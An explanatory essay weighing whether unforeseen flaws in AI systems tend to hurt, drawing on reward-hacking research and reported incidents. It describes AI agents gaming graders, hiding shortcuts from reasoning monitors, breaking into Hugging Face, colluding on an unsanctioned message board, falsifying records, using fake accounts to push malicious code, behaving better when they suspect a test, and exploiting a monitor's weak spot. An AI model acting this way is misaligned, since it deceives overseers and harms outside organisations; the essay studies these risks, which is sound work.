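change in a trait's share = covariance of success and the trait ÷ average success

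Suppose half of a model's answers involve working out what the grader checks, and these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. The covariance between this trait and success is 0.025, and dividing it by the average success rate of 0.55 gives the increase in the share of answers with the trait, which is 4.5 points. The share therefore rises from 50% to 54.5% after one round, and to about 86% after ten rounds if the success rates stay the same.

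A trick that gives the same advantage in only one kind of task out of ten spreads more slowly. If the model applies it everywhere and it makes no difference elsewhere, it succeeds 51% of the time against 50% for other answers, and after ten rounds its share is only about 55%. Paying attention to the grader can help in almost any task, so training on a wide variety of tasks may favor it over narrower habits. Højmark and colleagues expect further RL to strengthen reward-seeking for much the same reason. The example assumes that the model applies each habit to every task, but a real network could also learn to use the narrow trick only in the kind of task where it works.

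The experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* used a small artificial system whose fixed reward depended on an action's quality. The researchers added a trait that had no effect on the reward and varied its correlation with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no available action displayed the trait, it could not spread or decline, however well actions with the trait would have scored.

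Training can't reinforce a move that the model never makes, which gives some protection against loopholes nobody foresaw. That protection is limited because training involves so many attempts. A move that turns up once in a million answers would turn up about ten times in ten million. A model that has learned to work out how it will be scored may also find a new loophole after training has ended.

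In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded a model for exploiting known flaws in programming tasks. The model became more likely to sabotage code and the oversight of AI systems, and to pretend to share its developers' aims, although the training had not rewarded sabotage. Telling a model during training that exploiting such flaws is acceptable reduces these effects, since the model then isn't learning to defy its instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that this helps only partly.

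Pope's advice not to reward a system for doing bad things holds up well here. The developers could have corrected the rewards that caused the trouble if they had noticed the cheating, but noticing cheating is much of the practical difficulty.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so developers can often see a model planning a shortcut and might be tempted to penalize such thoughts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a model's written reasoning came under this kind of pressure. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model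 did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

If those features rose in step with the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model discussed openly would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Developers who counted only the openly discussed hacks would have seen a small improvement. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant.

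The run shows that shortcuts can disappear from a model's reasoning faster than from its behavior. A penalty on certain words would discourage those words whatever the model's motives, so the run doesn't show that the model intended to conceal anything. It also doesn't show whether the shortcuts were new to the developers.

Models can also attend to their graders without any such penalty and without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's measurements of its models' internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between tasks that were easy and hard to cheat on, and this difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of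 the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward, which suggests that the representation contributed to its performance.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI systems seeking a loophole their developers had not anticipated happened by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' records, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

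OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task. The benchmark included such tasks by mistake, because it is hard to know in advance whether someone can exploit a given flaw. An agent could pass an impossible task only by cheating, so the benchmark inadvertently rewarded the behavior it was supposed to rule out. The agents also discovered that they could communicate, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

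METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early press reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any of the tasks. But they thought the scorer would also check whether they had obtained their answers in the intended way, so they tried to learn more about it and to make their cheating look legitimate. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never built such a check, and the original cheat would have worked.

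Yudkowsky predicted that blocking one bad strategy would lead a strong optimizer to a similar one. In this case, the block was imaginary but had the same effect. The agents optimized for their own idea of the scorer, which nobody had written down or tested, and this led them to a company that had nothing to do with the benchmark's scoring.

The designers had not foreseen that some tasks were impossible, that the agents could communicate, or that they would attack an outside company to learn about their grader. The agents were undoubtedly searching. According to METR, many joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside the scope of their tasks. Pooling their efforts also made the search more likely to succeed. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.2% chance of finding a particular loophole, there would be about a 91% chance that at least one of them found it and could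 tell the others.

It is harder to tell whether ability or training made this more likely. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype the company did not intend to release. The investigators call it highly persistent and attribute only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests persistence matters, but comparing the models would also require knowing how many agents ran on each and how many had impossible tasks. Greenblatt adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If the boards helped them score well, training might have strengthened the habit, but the investigation did not cover that period. METR has since called for independent research into how training and working conditions produce such motives.

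The agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, and some worked on ways to falsify their own records. More than 7% of the records investigators analyzed contained falsified entries, all of them small, easily noticed tests. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A representative example of the worst cases was a malicious code change that an agent submitted with a misleading description. This is close to the mixed result that Christiano's distinction allows for, in which systems readily exploit gaps in their scoring but show little sign of plotting against their developers. Hugging Face suffered a real attack regardless of the agents' motives.

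Some agents behaved in ways that simple score-seeking doesn't explain. They risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs on purpose, to gather information for the group. Some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing a cheat, so they would have had little to lose. But an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help.

The investigators covered only about a week of activity and had to analyze much of the material with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their sample consisted mostly of agents that had used the message board, so it offers little evidence about the many more that had not. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the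 blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last.

### Accidents without a search

Other accidents look similar but have a different cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The designers did not foresee this connection, and Claude did not have to search for it.

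Anthropic's search for such cases shows how hard they can be to find. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. That scan missed other records that involved internet access, including those of the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, and an automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that serious break-ins of this kind were rare. But the filter looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed failures that didn't involve the internet.

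Research on how models fail gives a further reason to doubt that advanced systems will be relentless searchers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, separates errors into a systematic part and a random part. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is making a systematic error, while one that gives ten different wrong answers is making a mostly random one. The researchers call the random share of total error *incoherence*. Models became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent. The researchers therefore think future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

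Incoherence is the share of a model's errors that are random, so it can rise while both random and systematic errors fall. If a model's systematic errors fall from 6% of answers to 3% while its random errors fall from 4% to 3%, its incoherence rises from 40% to 50%, but it still makes systematic errors that a search could exploit. The Hugging Face agents also kept up a common effort over several days. Incoherence does make sustained plans less likely to succeed, especially for a single agent working alone, but agents that stray from the plan matter less when hundreds of them share their results.

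### Do newer models behave better?

Newer, more capable models do not always exploit more loopholes than their predecessors. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios, including a chess game and a situation in which the model might be shut down. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even after instructions not to, but Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found large differences between models from different developers. Training choices therefore considerably influence how often a model cheats, as Pope would expect.

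The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more serious incident. During one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both AISI and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because training had improved or because they were more often aware they were being tested.

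A calculation shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it thinks a situation is real and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 10% of the time, testers will see it misbehave in about 18% of cases. If the next model has the same tendencies but suspects a test 90% of the time, testers will see a rate of about 4%, even though its behavior in real use has not improved.

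Models sometimes recognize tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely said so, but the researchers treat that rate as a lower bound on awareness, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it and developers often reveal little of a model's reasoning. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues collected, models described a choice between the grader's wishes and the user's as a trap and picked whatever they thought the evaluators wanted to see. A falling rate of misbehavior is therefore good news only if testers can show that the model believes the situation is real.

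In early 2026, METR, an independent reviewer, examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge. Keeping one going against determined opposition would require much more ability than starting it.

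In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and thought it was probably right. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if the risk were higher. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

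If the risk is low because of models' current limits, it will not stay low as models improve unless something else replaces that protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations, in its table of contents, that the relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had seen this happen in simulated agents four years earlier.

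## Is an unknown error more likely to hurt than to help?

Yudkowsky admitted in a 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless that his account of advanced AI must be wrong somewhere, but he took little comfort from this. Someone building a rocket for the first time will also be wrong about something, he said, but it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel and steer more easily than its builder had feared. He thought an error that made AI easy to control would be similarly surprising.

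### The engineer and the commentator

A rocket works only if nearly everything in it works. Suppose it has ten parts, each with a 90% chance of working, and a fault in any of them destroys it. If the faults are independent, the chance of a successful flight is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A valve that works better than its designer expected can't make up for a cracked fuel tank, so design errors usually hurt.

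In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope replied that Yudkowsky is more like an outside commentator listing reasons the rocket will fail than the engineer building it. If the engineer is wrong about rockets, the odds of a successful flight should fall, but if the commentator is wrong, they should rise. Suppose the commentator called the fuel pump hopeless, but it is as reliable as the other nine parts. The chance of success then rises from almost nothing to 35%.

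Pope's point also holds when nobody knows which of the commentator's arguments is wrong. Suppose the commentator starts with even odds. Three arguments each triple the odds of failure, and one argument for success divides them by three, which gives a 90% chance of failure. If one of the four arguments, picked at random, is worthless, there is a three-in-four chance that it is a pessimistic one, in which case the chance of failure falls to 75%. Otherwise it rises to 96%. The average, weighted by how likely each case is, is about 80%.

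Pope could make sense of Yudkowsky's remark only if Yudkowsky had started by giving humanity something like a one-in-a-million chance and then found enough encouraging evidence to raise it to one in 10,000. Nothing else Yudkowsky has said suggests that he did.

The remark can be read more charitably. A commentator who thinks three parts are hopeless can be wrong about one of them and still be right that the rocket will fail. Suppose he puts the chance of failure at 95%, which is the right figure given what he knows. If he could learn everything else, 19 times out of 20 he would find that the rocket was certain to fail, and his estimate would rise by 5 points. One time in 20 he would find that it was going to fly, and his estimate would drop by 95 points. These changes cancel out on average. Yudkowsky can therefore be right that most of what he doesn't know is bad news, but this gives no one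 a reason to raise the estimate.

### Solutions that nobody thought of

A commenter on Pope's essay, very probably the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, objected to the rocket analogy for another reason. He argued that people who assess a technical problem in advance will be too pessimistic if they foresee a difficulty but not its solution, and he thought this was not unusual. For example, it is easy to see that the heat of re-entry could destroy a spacecraft, but much harder to think of inventing a new kind of heat-resistant tile. He was criticizing only the analogy and took no position on how dangerous AI is.

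Another reader answered that Yudkowsky's claim was about accidents. People often overlook solutions, but they seldom solve a technical problem without noticing. It would be strange if Thomas Edison had chosen tungsten for his light bulbs without thinking hard about filaments, and the change to tungsten took decades.

The history of rocketry partly supports this reader. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* describes how much work went into the heat shield of the American space shuttle. Parts of the craft had to withstand temperatures from about −155 °C to 1,650 °C. Engineers designed thousands of tiles with complicated curves, fitted them around hatches and instruments, and developed a new material, reinforced carbon-carbon, for the most exposed places. The search for fuels was more dangerous. One early candidate for the oxidizer, the chemical that burns with the fuel, tended to explode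 and blow off fingers. Researchers mostly gave up on a promising group of fuels that needed no separate oxidizer, because these fuels blew up at random.

But the rocket builders also depended on people who weren't trying to reach the Moon, such as the chemists who first liquefied hydrogen and the metallurgists who made aluminum cheap. Scolding them for working on something else would have been a mistake. Problems rarely go away while everybody ignores them, but people often solve part of one while working on another. Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers did this when their new algorithms turned out to avoid weaknesses that AI models later found in the old ones. One participant in the exchange about rockets thought alignment already had its equivalent of the heat-resistant tile, in methods that build human preferences into pretraining.

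The reader who defended Yudkowsky admitted that outside observers often overestimate how hard something is. Pope gives two examples from machine learning. Ian Goodfellow invented generative adversarial networks, a way of training AI systems to produce images, and got them working in less than a day. Yudkowsky had assumed they were too temperamental to have worked on the first try. Very large networks can learn general patterns, though theorists of statistical learning had expected them only to memorize their training examples. Someone replied that other people had reportedly tried ideas similar to Goodfellow's and failed, and that few researchers publish their failures, so he may have been unusually good.

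These surprises do resemble a rocket that flies twice as high as expected, but they concern the network's capability. A network that learns far more than its designers predicted may be no easier to steer, and if it becomes capable sooner than they planned, they have less time to learn how to steer it. A comparable list of alignment methods that worked much better than their inventors had hoped would be stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's argument.

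### Whether plans are usually too hopeful

Yudkowsky also seems to think that nearly everyone is biased toward optimism about hard problems. One of his defenders suggested that the bias might arise because people imagine a solution by listing the features it should have, without checking that the features can occur together. For example, half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treated these as independent features would conclude that a quarter of all whole numbers are both. The defender saw the same mistake in forecasts for factory-grown meat, which assumed progress on every measure at once, even though a larger tank improves some measures and a smaller tank improves others.

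Rohin Shah, whom the defender was arguing with, replied that the same shortcut can also make people too pessimistic. A quarter of all whole numbers are both even and divisible by 4, because every number divisible by 4 is even, but the shortcut multiplies a half by a quarter and gives an eighth. He gave the example of OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for which a fairly standard algorithm turned out to be enough. Experts had thought it highly improbable that one algorithm would have all the abilities they had listed as necessary, such as long-range planning and coordination with teammates.

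Shah saw no reason to expect errors in one direction more than the other, but the size of the possible error depends on how people reason. Suppose a plan needs two features, each with a 50% chance. Treating them as independent gives 25%, but the true figure could be zero if they conflict or 50% if they always go together. If the plan needs ten such features, assuming independence gives about 0.1%, while the true figure could still be as high as 50%. Optimists should therefore worry about conflicts between the parts of a short, attractive plan, and pessimists should worry when their case is a long list of things that all have to go right.

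To check for the first of these mistakes, Yudkowsky's defenders recommend describing at least one concrete case that has every feature at once. A number that is both even and odd fails this test because nobody can name one. They complain that hardly anyone describes such a case for hopeful futures with advanced AI.

### Getting it right the first time

Errors hurt less when people can correct them, and Yudkowsky thinks this is where AI differs most from ordinary engineering. In the podcast interview he said that with unlimited attempts, researchers would probably produce a safe system after about 50 years. He worries that the first serious failure will kill everyone. When SpaceX's Starship rocket failed on its first full launch in 2023, he compared aligning a superhuman AI system to landing such a rocket safely on the first try.

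One critic accepted the comparison for the sake of argument and asked how much more it would cost to succeed without ever having flown a rocket that large. Developers could manage an extra 10%. Doubling the cost would be a problem but nowhere near doom, and multiplying it by ten would create a hard political problem. The critic argued that the Starship failure shows only that SpaceX found it cheaper to risk an explosion. The critic also thought Yudkowsky was confusing being unable to retry after a failed launch with being unable to experiment beforehand, using smaller rockets and separate engines.

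Another commenter thought the critic underestimated the cost of making failure less likely. He said that reducing the chance of failure from 10% to 1% might take ten times the money and time, and that no budget would reduce it to zero. Experienced programmers, he said, routinely write almost flawless code of a kind they know well, but almost never on the first try. Even so, he expected many chances to learn as language models improved.

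Experiments find errors that appear on a small scale, while they do little harm, but miss those that appear only when the system becomes more capable. If smaller systems fail in much the same ways as larger ones, testing will reveal most unknown errors in time. Otherwise the errors that remain after testing will tend to be the dangerous ones, since testing has already removed the others.

### What a search can act on

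The rocket argument treats all surprises alike, whereas the argument from optimization pressure depends on something selecting them.

| Unforeseen development | How it comes about | A harmful example | A helpful example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An option open to an AI system | The system finds and chooses it | A road across thin ice | A new tunnel |
| A fact about training or safeguards | It is true before anyone learns it | A monitor misses one type of sabotage | A model keeps its good habits on unfamiliar tasks |
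| An event in society | Chance and many people's decisions produce it | A war interrupts safety work | A treaty slows a race between companies |

The argument applies directly only to the options open to an AI system. No search selected the facts about training for being inconvenient, so before anyone investigates, such a fact could turn out to help or to hurt.

Errors that cancel out on average can still make failure more likely when an optimizer can exploit them. Suppose a company's monitor watches for 20 types of sabotage, and its engineers believe it catches 90% of each. In reality it catches 50% of one type and about 92% of each of the other 19, so the average is still 90%. A system that chose among these types at random would escape detection 10% of the time, as the engineers expected, but a system that had found the weak spot and kept using it would escape half the time.

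Developers can benefit from surprises in the same way. Suppose they have ten training methods that look equally promising, but whose true quality varies around 50 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A method picked at random will average 50, but the best of the ten will average about 65. Unpredicted variation helps whoever gets to choose among the results, and both the developers and the AI system may be choosing.

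Most events in society have no single optimizer behind them. A comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which revisits Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, argues that a treaty to stop AI development becomes more likely as more technical experts support it. To support it, they would have to believe both that the risk is real and that an indefinite stop is better than doing one's best with alignment. Today, an AI system's search doesn't decide whether they believe this. But companies and governments do search for advantages, and a rule that bans one profitable type of model will push companies toward the most similar legal one. AI systems that advise ministers or run companies could also influence such events, and the argument from optimization pressure would then apply to more of them.

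Some unexpected events might help by frightening people into acting in time. Yudkowsky doubts this would do much good. He pointed out that Covid killed about a million Americans and, as far as he could tell, the authorities learned very little from it. He also expected that a mass crash of self-driving cars would lead to rules about cars but not about more general AI. His examples are a reason not to count on a warning. But governments have sometimes learned from disasters, and they would learn more from a small accident with an obvious cause than from a confusing one.

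### What the unchecked options are like

A strong search reaches unchecked options more often, but the resulting harm depends on what share of the high-scoring ones are harmful. Suppose a weak search ends on an unchecked option 1% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and that the checked options are safe. If 2% of the unchecked options they choose are harmful, the strong search causes harm 1.8% of the time. If 60% are harmful, it causes harm 54% of the time. The strong search causes harm 90 times as often as the weak one in both cases, but only the 54% figure would be a good reason to cancel the project. In the thousand-option example, the harmful share was 100% by assumption.

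The harmful share can be low, as it is in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game without studying any human games, so nothing kept it near the moves people knew. Its unfamiliar moves were generally good because the rules of Go define a win exactly and the program could play as many games against itself as it needed. Pope points out that nobody can generate a million scientific advances and score them objectively in the same way. Programming tasks lie in between, and in the experiments on reward hacking, models found tricks that passed incomplete tests. The harmful share therefore depends mostly on the scoring. It should be small when a high score is the same thing as success, and much larger when the score is someone's impression of success.

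Yudkowsky's side also has a more general reason to expect a large share of unknown errors to hurt. A comment on *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A* compares surviving advanced AI to solving an engineering problem. Finding that the problem is weirder than expected doesn't solve it, and almost all sets of actions would still fail to produce the outcome people want.

Another reader listed ways in which even an indifferent superintelligence might spare us. It might decide that leaving Earth quickly was worth more than the planet's materials, that taking the planet apart was too risky, or that people were useful. It might also have a reason that only a superintelligence could think of. Someone objected that if we can explain why the system would leave as easily as why it would stay, we know nothing. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to a list of reasons why the system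 would stay.

The comment about engineering is right about actions chosen at random, but a trained system doesn't choose at random. A system trying to escape human control also has an engineering problem, since nearly all of its possible plans would fail and its first serious attempt would be as untested as a first rocket. Something that neither side foresaw could easily ruin that attempt. Greater intelligence would help the system recover from surprises, but some things may be impossible however well it plans. One reader of the transcript remarked that even a perfect Go player couldn't beat a top program after giving it a 20-stone head start.

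### Four probabilities

An unknown error in an AI system causes lasting disaster only if a serious flaw exists, the system exploits it, defenders miss it until it is too late to prevent the harm, and the harm is irreparable. The overall chance is the product of the four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are invented and describe two views of the same system.

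| Step | If the system searches hard and defenses are weak | If training mostly works and defenses are strong |
|---|---|---|
| A serious flaw exists | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The system exploits it | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Defenders miss it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The harm is irreparable | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All four | 29% | 0.3% |

The first view gives a risk 90 times as high as the second, even though the two agree on how likely a flaw is. If both sides became certain that there was a flaw, the risks would rise only to 36% and 0.4%, so finding out that designers always overlook something would do very little to settle the disagreement.

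Optimization pressure mainly affects the second step, the chance that the system exploits the flaw. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's figure of 0.2 for that step and kept the other figures, the pessimist's overall 29% would fall to 6.4%. Accepting only the optimist's figure for the defenders would give 7.2%, and accepting only the figure for the harm would give 5.8%. Improving any of the three would be worthwhile, but no single improvement would reach the optimist's 0.3%.

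Someone who thinks the two views are equally likely should average the results, which gives about 15%. Averaging the probabilities for each step first and then multiplying gives less than 7%. The second method is wrong because the steps are not independent. A system that searches harder is also likely to be harder to correct.

Even at the optimistic figure, 100 independent systems would have a 27% chance of causing at least one irreparable harm. Yudkowsky would put the probability of every step much closer to 1, and four steps at 0.95 each give 81%. In 2023, Pope estimated the overall risk of doom at about 5%, which falls between the two columns. The argument from optimization pressure is compatible with any of these estimates, depending on how likely someone thinks the last three steps are.

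### Counting the argument once

A builder who quotes $100,000 for a house renovation might include $20,000 for surprises. If a pipe bursts and costs $3,000 to fix, he doesn't raise the quote, because the allowance already covers problems like that. He should raise it only if surprises are using up the allowance faster than he expected, for instance if he has spent $15,000 of it with a quarter of the work done.

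Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI, 6% from dangers she can describe and 4% from ones she can't. The 4% already reflects her view that a strong optimizer will find what its designers missed. When researchers discover a new loophole, she should first ask whether the 4% already allowed for that kind of loophole. If it did, the risk from the loophole moves from the 4% to the 6%, and the total may stay at 10%.

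New evidence counts when it is more likely on one view than another. Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident that advanced systems generally seek out loopholes. If they do, she expects a 90% chance that a serious incident will come to light this year. If they don't, she expects a 50% chance, since accidents happen anyway. An incident should raise her confidence to 73%, and a year without one should lower it to 23%. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average to her original 60%. If she became more worried after every incident but never less worried after a quiet year, she would end up nearly certain that the systems seek loopholes, whether or not they do.

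She also has to notice when several pieces of news report the same event. If ten articles described the same break-in and she treated each as a separate incident, her 60% would rise to 99.8%.

Optimists can make the same mistake. Someone whose estimate already assumes that developers will find a useful new safeguard about once a year has no reason to become much more hopeful when they find one, but should start to worry if several years pass without any.
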